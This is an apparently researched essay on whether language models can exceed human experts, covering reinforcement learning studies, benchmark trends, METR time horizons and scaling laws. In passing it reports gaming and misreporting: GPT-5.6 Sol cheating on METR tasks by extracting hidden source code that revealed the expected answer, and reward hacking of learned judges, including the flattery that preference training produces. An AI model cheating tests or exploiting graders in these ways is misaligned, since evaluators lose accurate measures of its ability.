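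Pretraining would penalise a proof better than any person's, but training on results rewards it the same as any other proof that reaches the right answer. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this method also needs no human feedback. People still choose the problems and supply the answer key, but they no longer provide worked solutions.

Reinforcement learning still starts from imitation. A model that learned to write by predicting human text produces the first 16 solutions, and the training can only reward what that model produces among them. Researchers therefore disagree about whether reinforcement learning creates ability or only makes existing ability more reliable.

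### New ability or steadier ability

Researchers try to settle this with a measure called pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt at a problem succeeds independently with probability p, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1 - p)^k$$

A model that solves a problem 5% of the time usually fails on a single attempt, but its chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts is 1 − 0.95^100, or 99.4%. If training raises the 5% to 90%, users will notice a large improvement, even though the original model could already find the solution. The clearest sign of new ability would be the trained model solving a problem that the original model never solves, however many attempts it gets.

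Training can also improve the first attempt while reducing the number of problems a model can solve at all. Suppose a model starts out with a 5% chance on every problem in a test. After training it has a 90% chance on four-fifths of them and no chance on the rest:

| Attempts per problem | Solved at least once, before training | Solved at least once, after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 72% |
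| 10 | 40% | 80% |
| 100 | 99.4% | 80% |

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports this pattern in real models. It compares open models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, with 7 to 32 billion weights, before and after reinforcement learning on maths, and includes similar tests on programming and on problems with pictures. The trained models solved more problems when given a single attempt, but the original models overtook them when given tens or hundreds. On a maths test called Minerva, an original model with 32 billion weights was about nine percentage points ahead at 128 attempts. In one training run, the share of problems solved on the first attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts fell.

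A model with hundreds of attempts can sometimes guess the right number, so Yue and colleagues read the solutions by hand for the hardest problems that the models had solved. On one set of school-level problems, the base model had solved 25 of the hardest, and for 24 of these at least one solution was properly reasoned. Lucky guesses also can't explain the programming results, since a program has to pass a whole set of tests.

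Yue and colleagues found that distillation, in which a model learns to imitate worked solutions from a stronger model, raised success at every number of attempts. In this comparison, imitation added more new ability than reinforcement learning did. This counts against the view that imitation sets the ceiling and reinforcement learning removes it, although distillation requires a stronger model to imitate.

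Researchers at NVIDIA thought that earlier training had been too short and too narrow. They argued that their approach, ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning), extends what a model can solve. *Scaling Up RL* (2025), one of their reports, describes a 1.5-billion-weight model trained on about 136,000 tasks in maths, programming, science, logic puzzles and following instructions. Its first-attempt scores rose by 14.7 percentage points in maths, 13.9 in programming and 54.8 in logic puzzles. Both sides of the dispute expect first-attempt scores to rise, so these gains can't settle it.

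In *The Invisible Leash*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), a team that included NVIDIA researchers, compared the ProRL models with their starting model question by question, allowing thousands of attempts at many of the questions. The second version of ProRL solved 48 questions that the starting model never solved, but failed to solve 175 that the starting model did. Both solved another 2,388. On a set of hard graph-colouring puzzles, an earlier version of ProRL got 96% right on the first attempt and the starting model got 12%, but with 2,048 attempts both got 100%. On one simple counting task, ProRL got 28% with a single attempt and the starting model got 4%, but with 1,024 attempts ProRL got 30% and the starting model got 40%.

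So prolonged training did expand ability, but on only 48 questions, 39 of them outside maths. Wu and colleagues found a larger advantage on three kinds of puzzle, including a different graph-colouring task, where ProRL stayed ahead at every number of attempts they tried. Bigger models also lost far fewer questions. One with 14 billion weights lost 23, gained 16 and kept 2,474.

Some newer evidence supports Yue and colleagues' finding. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that after reinforcement learning, a 14-billion-weight Qwen3 model improved by 2.1 points on the first attempt but fell from 66.7% to 63.3% at 64 attempts. The paper says this demonstrates that reinforcement learning enables the model to solve essentially no new problems, but the test had 30 problems, so the decline at 64 attempts is a difference of one problem. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) has broader evidence from trivia questions,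 which require little reasoning. Trained models were well ahead with up to 64 attempts, but the gap narrowed as attempts approached 256, which suggests that training mostly made facts the model already had easier to retrieve.

Scores can rise even when attempts are rewarded at random, whether or not the answer is right. In *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), random rewards at one checkpoint in a model's development raised its average accuracy on school-style maths problems by 26.8 percentage points, from 13.5%, and four of eight runs reached between 59% and 77.5%. Random rewards contain no information about maths, so the model must have had most of this ability already. A higher score after reinforcement learning therefore isn't proof that the model learned something from the grader. The effect was erratic, though, and at another checkpoint random rewards lowered average accuracy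 by 11.8 points.

The best evidence for new ability comes from tasks in which a model acts, sees what happens and acts again. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) covers a grid-navigation game, programming over several rounds and command-line tasks, using three training algorithms and several models of 4 to 8 billion weights. The trained models stayed ahead of their base models as the number of attempts grew. Yue and colleagues had suggested that earlier training might have lacked this kind of interaction.

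The length of the tasks may explain some of the difference. If a task has ten steps and a model gets each one right half the time, it completes the task about once in a thousand attempts. If training raises its success rate on each step to 95%, it completes the task 60% of the time, even though training has only made its existing skills more reliable. It is therefore much harder to tell new ability from more reliable ability in a week's work than in a single maths problem. pass@k also overstates how useful the base model is in practice, because someone with 256 different answers to a question still has to know which one is right.

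### Building on skills a model already has

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* why ordinary training so often stays within the base model's range. If all 16 attempts at a problem fail, every reward equals the group's average of zero, so every attempt scores zero in the formula and the model learns nothing from the problem. It therefore gets no information from the problems that would extend its ability most.

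Cai and colleagues tested a way round this on five models of 7 or 8 billion weights. They identified problems that each model could only just solve, or just failed to solve, within 256 attempts, and had it study a teacher's worked solutions to about 20 of them before reinforcement learning. They then repeated the process twice. Success within 256 attempts on three maths tests rose by an average of 9.8 percentage points over the base models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. The experiment shows that a few demonstrations can give a model a starting point for reinforcement learning, but they came from a teacher that could already solve the problems, so it doesn't show that a model can find the missing idea by itself.

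A model can sometimes make progress without a teacher if the problems are only slightly too hard. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) used artificial problems whose difficulty depends on the number of operations they need. Pretraining covered problems with two to ten operations. Reinforcement learning on these problems improved the model's first attempt but not its success within 128 attempts. Reinforcement learning on problems with 11 to 14 operations raised success within 128 attempts, both on those problems and on problems with 15 to 20. This may explain part of the disagreement over pass@k, since a base model that has mostly mastered a test has little room to improve on it.

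Combining known skills is another way to get beyond the training text. In the number game Countdown, a player combines given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, found that models trained on the game by reinforcement learning could solve games with more numbers than those in their training, using calculations with structures that were also new to them. They remained weak at certain lopsided structures. In *Composition-RL* (2026), models trained on pairs of maths problems, where the answer to the first feeds into the second, were tested on chains of three. A 4-billion-weight model scored 69.4%, against 40.3% after ordinary reinforcement learning, and a 30-billion-weight model scored 78.4%, against 58.5%.

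A model that has the component skills won't necessarily learn to combine them. *Select and Improve* (2026) reports that models learned through practice to solve problems with three to five parts if they had first seen examples of two-part problems. Without those examples, practice brought no improvement, even though the models could solve every part separately. This finding conflicts with an earlier experiment in which reinforcement learning did teach models to combine skills they already had. On the maths problems in *OMEGA* (2025), reinforcement learning worked well for skills that models had practised, but in most settings their accuracy stayed near zero on problems that needed a new strategy.

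These results may conflict less than they seem to. A model that knows the parts of a solution may occasionally put them together by chance. Reinforcement learning can make that rare success common, but it has nothing to reward if the model never succeeds. Small differences in earlier training could determine whether it ever does. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) cites a model that stopped improving under reinforcement learning, then improved steadily once its developers gave it more text rich in certain reasoning habits.

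Models trained only by imitation also do poorly on unfamiliar combinations. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) tested questions that require a model to combine memorised facts with facts in the prompt. A model trained to imitate worked examples answered 90% of questions correctly when they were of a familiar kind, but only 18% when they were not. Reinforcement learning generalised better, though only in models that could already use each kind of fact separately.

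Almost all of these experiments used models with 1 to 32 billion weights, because few academic groups can afford to train larger ones. A larger model starts with more skills to combine. These results are therefore better evidence about how the method works than about how much it can improve the best commercial models.

### What a success costs

A model that must find a solution by chance before it can learn from it may need a great many attempts. If it solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, a group of 16 attempts has a 1.6% chance of containing a success. A group of 512 has a 40% chance, but generating it takes 32 times as much compute. Harder tasks usually need longer attempts as well as more of them, which increases the compute further.

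Each attempt also yields very little information. Pretraining corrects the model's prediction of every token, but the simplest form of reinforcement learning gives a solution of several thousand tokens a single mark of right or wrong. *Scaling Up RL* describes training in batches of 16 attempts at each of 256 problems, or about 4,000 solutions per batch. The run took about three weeks on 32 advanced chips, or roughly 16,000 processor-hours, even though the model was tiny by current standards.

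NVIDIA's *Breaking Through Reinforcement Learning Training Limits with Scaling Rollouts in BroRL* reports that the gains from ProRL's longer training shrank after thousands of steps, and the model then stalled or began to get worse. NVIDIA next tried generating more attempts at each problem. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) gives a theoretical reason to expect some recovery from longer training. At first, training makes common solutions more likely at the expense of rare ones, but once the common ones have little left to gain, it may start to strengthen the rare ones. The paper demonstrates this only in a toy example with a handful of possible actions, and ProRL's results suggest that a real model can run into other problems first.

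A plateau of this kind doesn't have to be at human level. Its level depends on the starting model, the supply of problems at the right difficulty and the number of attempts training allows. AlphaGo Zero had a steady supply of suitable problems because it played against itself, so its opponent got stronger as it improved. For a language model, people or programs have to keep producing problems that are slightly too hard for it and have reliable answers.

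### Work without an answer key

Trustworthy answers are scarce even in science. The NVIDIA researchers started with a public collection of 274,000 science problems, extracted automatically from documents, and kept 25,000. They first dropped problems without a recoverable solution, then those where a strong existing model disagreed with the listed answer. This presumably removed many faulty answers, but it also removed any problem that the existing model got wrong, which works against the purpose of training a model to surpass existing ones.

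Outside maths, programming and parts of science, there is often no correct answer to compare a model's output with. As an example of a training task for following instructions, *Scaling Up RL* gives a request for a three-paragraph essay about machine learning. A program can count the paragraphs, but it can't judge whether the essay is good. *SARL* (2026) calls the dependence on objective answers a bottleneck for reinforcement learning.

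Developers can train a second model to judge quality, but the first model may then learn to exploit the judge's mistakes. For example, it might learn to write long or confident answers because the judge gives them higher scores. Researchers call this reward hacking. *DAPO* (2025), a widely used open training recipe, avoids learned judges because using them usually leads to reward hacking, and instead rewards only the correctness of the final answer.

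Judges trained on human preferences also reintroduce the human standard. The New Atlantis' 2024 essay *The Era of Predictive AI Is Almost Over* describes how this training can make models flattering and long-winded, because people tend to prefer such answers. It asks how useful human preferences are for training a system meant to know more than people do, and whether quantum mechanics fitted anyone's preferences about reality. An expert can often recognise a better answer than she could have written, so training on preferences can still make a model better than the people it learned to imitate, but her choices stop providing useful information when she can't tell which of two answers is better.

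Practice on checkable tasks might help models overcome the shortage of graders if it also improved their other work. Huan and colleagues (2025) tested more than 20 open reasoning models and found that most of those that did well in maths had not transferred those gains to other subjects. They then trained versions of one Qwen3 model on maths alone. Those trained by reinforcement learning generalised well to other kinds of task, while those trained by imitating solutions often lost general ability. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) similarly reports that reinforcement learning on maths disturbed a model's general abilities less than imitation did, though this is a much weaker result than an improvement in those abilities would be.

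We can learn little from this evidence about work that really can't be checked, because most of the tests of transfer also have answer keys. So do most of the tests in the broad collections on which scores have risen faster since reasoning models appeared. To find out whether practice at maths makes a model better at advising a client or running a department, someone would have to grade the advice or the management. If developers had a cheap and accurate way to do that, they could use it to train the model directly and wouldn't need transfer.

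## Test results since 2023: where models have passed human experts and where they have not

According to the ceiling claim, progress will slow near the level of the best human experts. A single test rarely stays useful long enough to check this. The tests that separated GPT-4 from its rivals in 2023 are far too easy for current models, and GPT-4 would get almost nothing right on the tests that replaced them.

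Epoch AI gets round this with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which puts many tests on one scale. The method treats the score of model m on benchmark b as

$$\text{score}_{m,b} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

where C_m is the model's ability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty and a_b is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose ability equals the difficulty scores 50%. A computer fits all these numbers together so that the formula matches the known scores as closely as possible. Two models don't need to have taken the same tests, provided that models in between took some of each. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch sets them by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150.

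On this scale GPT-4 scored 125.8 in March 2023, and o1, OpenAI's first full reasoning model, scored about 142 in December 2024. GPT-5 reached 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra reached 167 in September 2026. (Scores shift slightly whenever Epoch refits the index, and a later edition has GPT-4 at 126.2.)

Astra's score was also a fair test of the trend, because Epoch AI had fitted a straight line to the leading reasoning models using data from 1 September, two days before OpenAI began to release Astra. The line predicts a score of 165.3 for the release date, with a 90% prediction interval of 162.0 to 170.8. Astra scored slightly above the line, so the index shows no sign of the slowdown that news reports described in 2024 and 2025.

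If anything, progress sped up. Epoch's analysis of 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025 found that the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 afterwards. The date of the change is uncertain, with a 90% interval from March 2023 to August 2024. Epoch also didn't compare its model of two straight lines with smooth exponential growth, which might fit the scores as well.

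### Reasoning models and the 14-to-6 comparison

In a later analysis, Epoch found that the best score among reasoning models rose by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for other models. The reasoning models learned from checked results and the others mostly from what people wrote or preferred, so the difference could reflect an imitation ceiling. It could also reflect the greater computing power and newer data behind most of the reasoning models, because Epoch sorted the models largely by date. It counted everything up to and including GPT-4.5 (February 2025) as non-reasoning, apart from seven named models, and everything later as reasoning.

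The slower trend, for non-reasoning models, doesn't level off either. In Epoch's table, the best non-reasoning score rose by 0.3 points in the year after GPT-4 and by 11 points in the following year, from Claude 3 Opus to GPT-4.5. GPT-4's score is uncertain by several points, so the 0.3-point gain is unreliable. Still, a ceiling should slow progress towards the end of the period, and progress sped up instead.

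A better comparison holds pretraining fixed. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, made its reasoning model R1 by giving the base model behind its V3 chatbot further training, much of it reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. Epoch puts V3 at 133.1 and R1, released less than a month later, at 139.7. At 14 points a year, that 6.6-point gain equals nearly six months of progress, and Epoch estimates that R1 took about a fifth more computation to train in total than V3. Reinforcement learning may not explain the whole gain, because the extra training also included imitation of worked solutions and R1 writes much more before it answers. The gain isn't always so large. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 135.2, and its reasoning version scored 136.2 a month later.

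So training on results probably accounts for some of the acceleration, but we can't tell from the index how much. The steady rise rules out a plateau between 126 and 167 points. But nobody has put a human expert on the scale, so we don't know whether the best mathematician alive would score 140 or 240.

Companies also calculate versions of the index for their own models. OpenAI's version has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and estimated that Anthropic's version has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes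 METR's report, which was published on 5 November 2026.

The evidence for acceleration at Anthropic depends heavily on models that outsiders can't test. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, an essay on the report, concedes that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could see a single jump at Claude Mythos and otherwise no change of pace. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists METR's reasons for caution: the index measures tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real improvement, and progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. Anthropic also removed from the public version most of the evidence that METR had found most useful.

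### Measuring ability in human working time

METR is better known for a chart of the length of tasks that AI models can complete. It pays skilled people to attempt software tasks and records how long they take. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed, according to emptysqua.re's review of the method, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. People fail if they give up, submit a wrong answer or run out of time after eight hours. Models then attempt the same tasks with no time limit.

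For each model, METR fits a curve of success against task length. In simplified form, the chance of completing a task that takes people a time t is

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer and h is the 50% time horizon, the length at which the model succeeds half the time. If h is one hour and β is 1, the model completes 80% of 15-minute tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks. The horizon describes how hard the tasks are for people. The model itself may finish a one-hour task in two minutes.

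No single benchmark covers the whole range of task lengths. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that METR combined three sets of tasks, ranging from 66 single steps that take people 1 to 30 seconds to research problems on which most experts can make progress in eight hours. The first four time horizons below come from Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026), and the last comes from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

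| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Released March 2023 | About 4 minutes |
| o1 | Released December 2024 | About 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | Released August 2025 | About 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Released February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | Tested March 2026 | At least 16 hours |

The last two figures are very rough. METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, and the one for Mythos Preview from 8.5 to 55. To measure a horizon, METR needs some tasks that the model usually fails, and it was running out of them. Only 5 of its 228 tasks took people 16 hours or more.

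The estimates also depend on which tasks are used. When METR enlarged its collection in January 2026, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that this shortened the estimated doubling time since 2024 from 109 days to 89. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty.

The human times are uncertain as well, because METR treats each task's average as exact and ignores people who failed. ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis to account for both problems in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*. Counting the failures raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But if METR's harder tasks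 went to stronger people, the doubling time could be wrong too, and ErnestScribbler didn't have the data to test that.

Models can also cheat on tests. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had run with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The model's estimated time horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and scored these attempts (METR, 2026).

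METR's 20 November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

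The trend is strong evidence against a plateau in software work that skilled people can do. It can't show a model doing what no person can, because a task nobody can finish has no human completion time to plot. METR also compares models with skilled people who are new to the task, not with the world's best programmers or people who have worked on the same code for years.

### Hard tests and the people who set them

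Some tests were meant to stay difficult for years.

| Test | Human standard | Early score | Later score |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 (research-level mathematics) | Problems by professional mathematicians; no measured human score | About 5% (July 2025, original 50 problems) | 97.6% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026, corrected set of 43) |
| ARC-AGI-2 (visual puzzles) | At least two ordinary people solved every puzzle | Under 5% (spring 2025) | 84.6% (Gemini 3 Deep Think, February 2026) |
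| ARC-AGI-3 (unfamiliar games), Standard harness | People can solve every game | 0.5% (Claude Opus 4.6, March 2026) | 62.7% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3, Provider Adapter harness | The same | None | 99.9% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |
| Humanity's Last Exam (specialist questions) | Questions by subject experts; no measured human score | Under 10% (January 2025) | 48.4% without tools (Gemini 3 Deep Think, February 2026) |

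The two February 2026 scores are old by the standards of this field, and newer models may well do better.

A harness is the software that connects a model to a test. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the ARC tests, uses its Standard harness to compare models from different companies. The Provider Adapter harness adds features designed by OpenAI that manage which information stays available to the model during a long game. The foundation published both of Astra's scores on the same day, so the 37-point gap between them comes from the harness. The lower score is the right one for comparing Astra with other models, though the higher one is better evidence of the best Astra can do.

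None of these curves slows down as it approaches human level, but the human standard differs greatly from test to test. The ARC puzzles are easy for most people, so a model with a perfect score would match a group of ordinary people at learning unfamiliar rules, a skill that models had clearly lacked.

FrontierMath is much harder, and the rise from 5% to nearly 100% in 14 months is difficult to reconcile with any ceiling below the level of professional mathematicians. An individual mathematician probably couldn't match Astra across the whole set, because the problems come from so many specialities. But each problem's writer knew the answer, so full marks show that a model can do what some expert has already done, which even a strict believer in the imitation ceiling could accept.

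### When a test can't show a plateau

Once a score is close to 100%, it barely rises even when a model's ability improves. In Epoch's formula, a gain in ability that raises a score from 50% to 73% would raise a score of 95% only to 98%, which is about one more problem solved on a 43-problem test.

*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* measures how long a task Astra can do without writing out any working, which is when a single forward pass limits it most. Astra completed nearly all the tasks, so the researchers could say only that its 50% horizon was between 8 minutes and an hour, and probably 15 to 40 minutes. Using data up to April 2026, they had predicted horizons of 7 minutes by 2028 and 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

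Scores on a faulty benchmark can level off even earlier. SWE-bench Verified, for years the standard benchmark of programming ability, consists of 500 real problems from open-source software projects. A model writes a fix, and a program runs hidden tests on it. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% had tests that reject correct solutions.

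That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole benchmark, so a perfect programmer could score as low as 84%. If successive models scored slightly above 80%, their results would look like the plateau near human level expected under the ceiling claim, even if the models were still improving.

OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training, which raises their scores. A model that has memorized the accepted fix can pass a hidden test that a different but equally good fix would fail. Scores on a leaked test can keep rising after ability has stopped improving, so a rising SWE-bench curve is no better than a flat one as evidence of whether models are still improving. Epoch AI now rates the benchmark as flawed.

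Epoch also found errors in its own test, FrontierMath, that affected 42% of the problems, and it published a corrected version in June 2026. When a reference answer is wrong, a model that gives the right answer is marked wrong. Such errors are most likely in the hardest problems, because few people can check the answers, and those problems are needed to detect superhuman ability.

### Claims to have beaten the experts

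Stronger evidence comes from contests and unsolved problems, where nobody needs to write an answer key in advance.

*AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) reports that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. The paper is a preprint from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the University of Oxford, neither of which sells a model. The first result meets the best-expert standard, and the second meets the standard of a typical professional. Wide reading may explain part of the advantage, because a model can recall a relevant fact on almost any subject, but the advantage still counts if listeners really do change their minds or donate.

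An AI system has also won the Metaculus Cup, a public forecasting tournament. Forecasts are scored against actual events, so neither the developer nor a panel of judges can bias the result. Beating the people who entered is a strong standard, but it is not the same as beating the best forecasters working as a team. Diligence also helps, and software can revisit every question every day. Luck matters in any one tournament, so a series of wins would be much more convincing.

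AISI also tests models on a cyber range, a simulated company network that they have to break into and take over in many steps. Models have completed the whole attack. AISI runs the test itself, which makes the result more credible than a developer's claim. But AISI only estimated how long an expert would need, and no expert competed against the model. Completing the attack shows expert-level skill in simulated conditions, but not that a model outperforms experts.

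The hardest standard comes from mathematics, where models can be tested on problems that no one has solved. FrontierMath Erdős is a set of 68 open problems associated with the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. In a run with a fixed budget, AI solved two of them, or 3%, compared with 97.6% on Tier 4, where mathematicians already knew the answers. The open problems are probably harder than anything on a test with an answer key, because people have tried and failed to solve them, so the gap doesn't by itself show the sudden slowdown that the ceiling claim predicts. An imitation ceiling would also make the two solutions hard to explain, unless each turned out to need only a new combination of published ideas.

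In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by a model it hasn't released. Many include proofs whose every step has been checked by a computer using Lean, a proof-checking program. Someone still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the result described in the paper, and specialists have to judge whether that result is new or interesting. OpenAI warned that the papers without Lean proofs could contain errors. One of the most striking claims, a proof of the Hodge conjecture for a particular class of geometric objects, did not go through OpenAI's standard procedure. Outsiders can't rerun the model, so they can't tell how many other attempts failed.

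A few correct proofs of results that mathematicians had long sought would refute the claim that language models can't surpass the best people, even if many of the less important manuscripts turn out to be wrong. Claimed proofs of such results are now arriving faster than specialists can assess them. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, mentions that AI helped settle a problem that mathematicians had failed to solve for 87 years. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a review of a later OpenAI model's safety documents, notes in passing that somebody has used Claude to produce a claimed Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous unsolved problem in mathematics. A claim this significant needs independent confirmation before it counts as evidence.

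Some claims of superhuman performance have no stated standard. When OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, company researcher Noam Brown wrote that the model surpasses top human intelligence in some domains. *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, which quotes him, reports users' complaints that the model often fails to work out what they want.

### Does strength follow checkability?

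Models do worse when success is a matter of judgment. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents completed all the engineering themselves, but the researchers who wrote those papers read the results and rejected both. A second run on one of the questions with GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar result. Two cases are a very small sample, and researchers may be hard on an outsider's attempt at their own project.

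METR's November update includes similar tasks. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's researchers didn't consider any of the tests useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) adds that the newest models, such as Claude Opus 5.5, are now "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, after being clearly below it a year earlier. Progress at designing tests has been slower than progress on software tasks, but it has not plateaued.

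Even in programming, passing automated tests is easier than satisfying an expert. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026), a short news summary, reports that the software's maintainers rejected half of the AI-written fixes that had passed SWE-bench's tests, because of poor code quality or broken conventions. AI does even worse at paid work. MIT FutureTech's *New MIT research overturns prior view* (2026) cites findings, current in April 2026, that AI failed at more than 95% of remote freelance projects.

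This fits the training experiments, in which reinforcement learning improved models most where a program could grade the result. But the design of the tests could produce the same pattern. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks favour tasks a machine can mark as right or wrong. Those tasks also tend to be tidy in other ways. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin quotes METR's own list of how its tasks differ from real work: they involve no other agents, rarely require using a limited resource sparingly and seldom punish mistakes. A model might therefore fail at a freelance project because the client's instructions were vague or the files were disorganised, even if a program could have graded the finished work.

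Models don't always do best on the work that is easiest to check. Mathematical proofs are among the easiest work to check, yet AI solved only two of the 68 Erdős problems. Checking helps only if a model sometimes succeeds, as in reinforcement learning. Models seem to beat champions at persuasion, which has no correct answers to check against, but they have a lot of written argument to learn from, and listeners' reactions can at least be measured. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that agents inside the company succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models, although code is usually easy to test.

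How easily answers can be checked probably explains a good deal of where models are strong, but difficulty, missing context and the amount of relevant training text matter too. To separate these effects, researchers could give models pairs of equally long and messy tasks, one that a program can grade and one that only an expert can. This would be expensive, because experts have to read every answer and often disagree. Matt Putz, one of the METR researchers behind the November update, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish. A model could stop improving at choosing research questions, and it might take a year or more to grade enough attempts to notice.

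## Scaling trends and expert forecasts of a slowdown

People who predict a slowdown usually base their argument on the computing power and text that go into LLMs rather than on test scores. Developers have mostly improved the models by using much more of both each time, and they can't keep multiplying either forever. How much that limit matters depends on how much each increase improves the models.

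Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, a team at DeepMind, measured this in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). They trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted one formula to the results:

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{a}} + \frac{B}{D^{b}}$$

L is the prediction loss, averaged over tokens. N is the number of parameters (weights), and A/N^a is the part of the loss that shrinks as the network grows. D is the number of training tokens, and B/D^b is the part that shrinks with more text. E, the irreducible loss, would remain even with an infinite network and infinite text. The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28.

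The team's own model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion parameters and learned from 1.4 trillion tokens. The formula gives these losses for it and for larger versions:

| | Size term | Text term | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.937 |
| Ten times the parameters | 0.038 | 0.163 | 1.891 |
| Ten times the text | 0.083 | 0.086 | 1.859 |
| Ten times both | 0.038 | 0.086 | 1.814 |
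| A hundred times both | 0.017 | 0.045 | 1.752 |

Each tenfold increase in parameters cuts the remaining size term by 54%, and each tenfold increase in text cuts the remaining text term by 48%, so the gains keep shrinking. Training computation grows roughly with N times D, so the last two rows would take about 100 and 10,000 times as much as Chinchilla did. The first hundredfold increase in computation lowers the loss by 0.12, and the second lowers it by 0.06.

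### What the floor means

E measures how unpredictable the text is. It doesn't mark the point where a model has learned everything people can teach it. A loss of 1.69 is equivalent to always choosing between about 5.4 equally likely tokens, and much of that uncertainty comes from writers' freedom to phrase things differently. Human ability doesn't appear in the formula. On the loss curve, human performance would be well above E, because by 2022 people were already worse than small models at guessing the next token.

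Nobody has observed the floor either. Researchers estimate it by extending a curve, so the estimate depends on how they fit the curve. In *Chinchilla Scaling: A replication attempt* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues reconstructed the data from the graphs in the DeepMind paper, and their corrected fit put the floor, E, at about 1.82. If they are right, no amount of computing power would bring the loss down to the values in the table's last two rows.

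We can also infer little about a model's abilities from a smooth loss curve, because the loss is an average over all tokens and most tokens are easy or unimportant. Suppose one token in 10,000 is the answer to a kind of problem that a model can't solve, and the model gives the right answer a probability of 1%. If it learns to solve these problems and the probability rises to 90%, its average loss falls by 0.00045, a hundredth of the gain from making Chinchilla ten times bigger. The curve would look the same whether that whole gain came from a hundred new skills of this kind or from slightly better guesses about punctuation.

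### How much text is left

In 2022 Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated that developers would use up the supply of high-quality text, such as books, news and scientific papers, before 2026. They expected lower-quality text to last until between 2030 and 2050. In their 2024 revision of the paper, *Will we run out of data?*, they estimated the usable stock of public human-written text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a wide margin of error, and projected that models would be training on all of it by some point between 2026 and 2032. They changed their forecast partly because carefully filtered web pages had proved as useful as curated collections.

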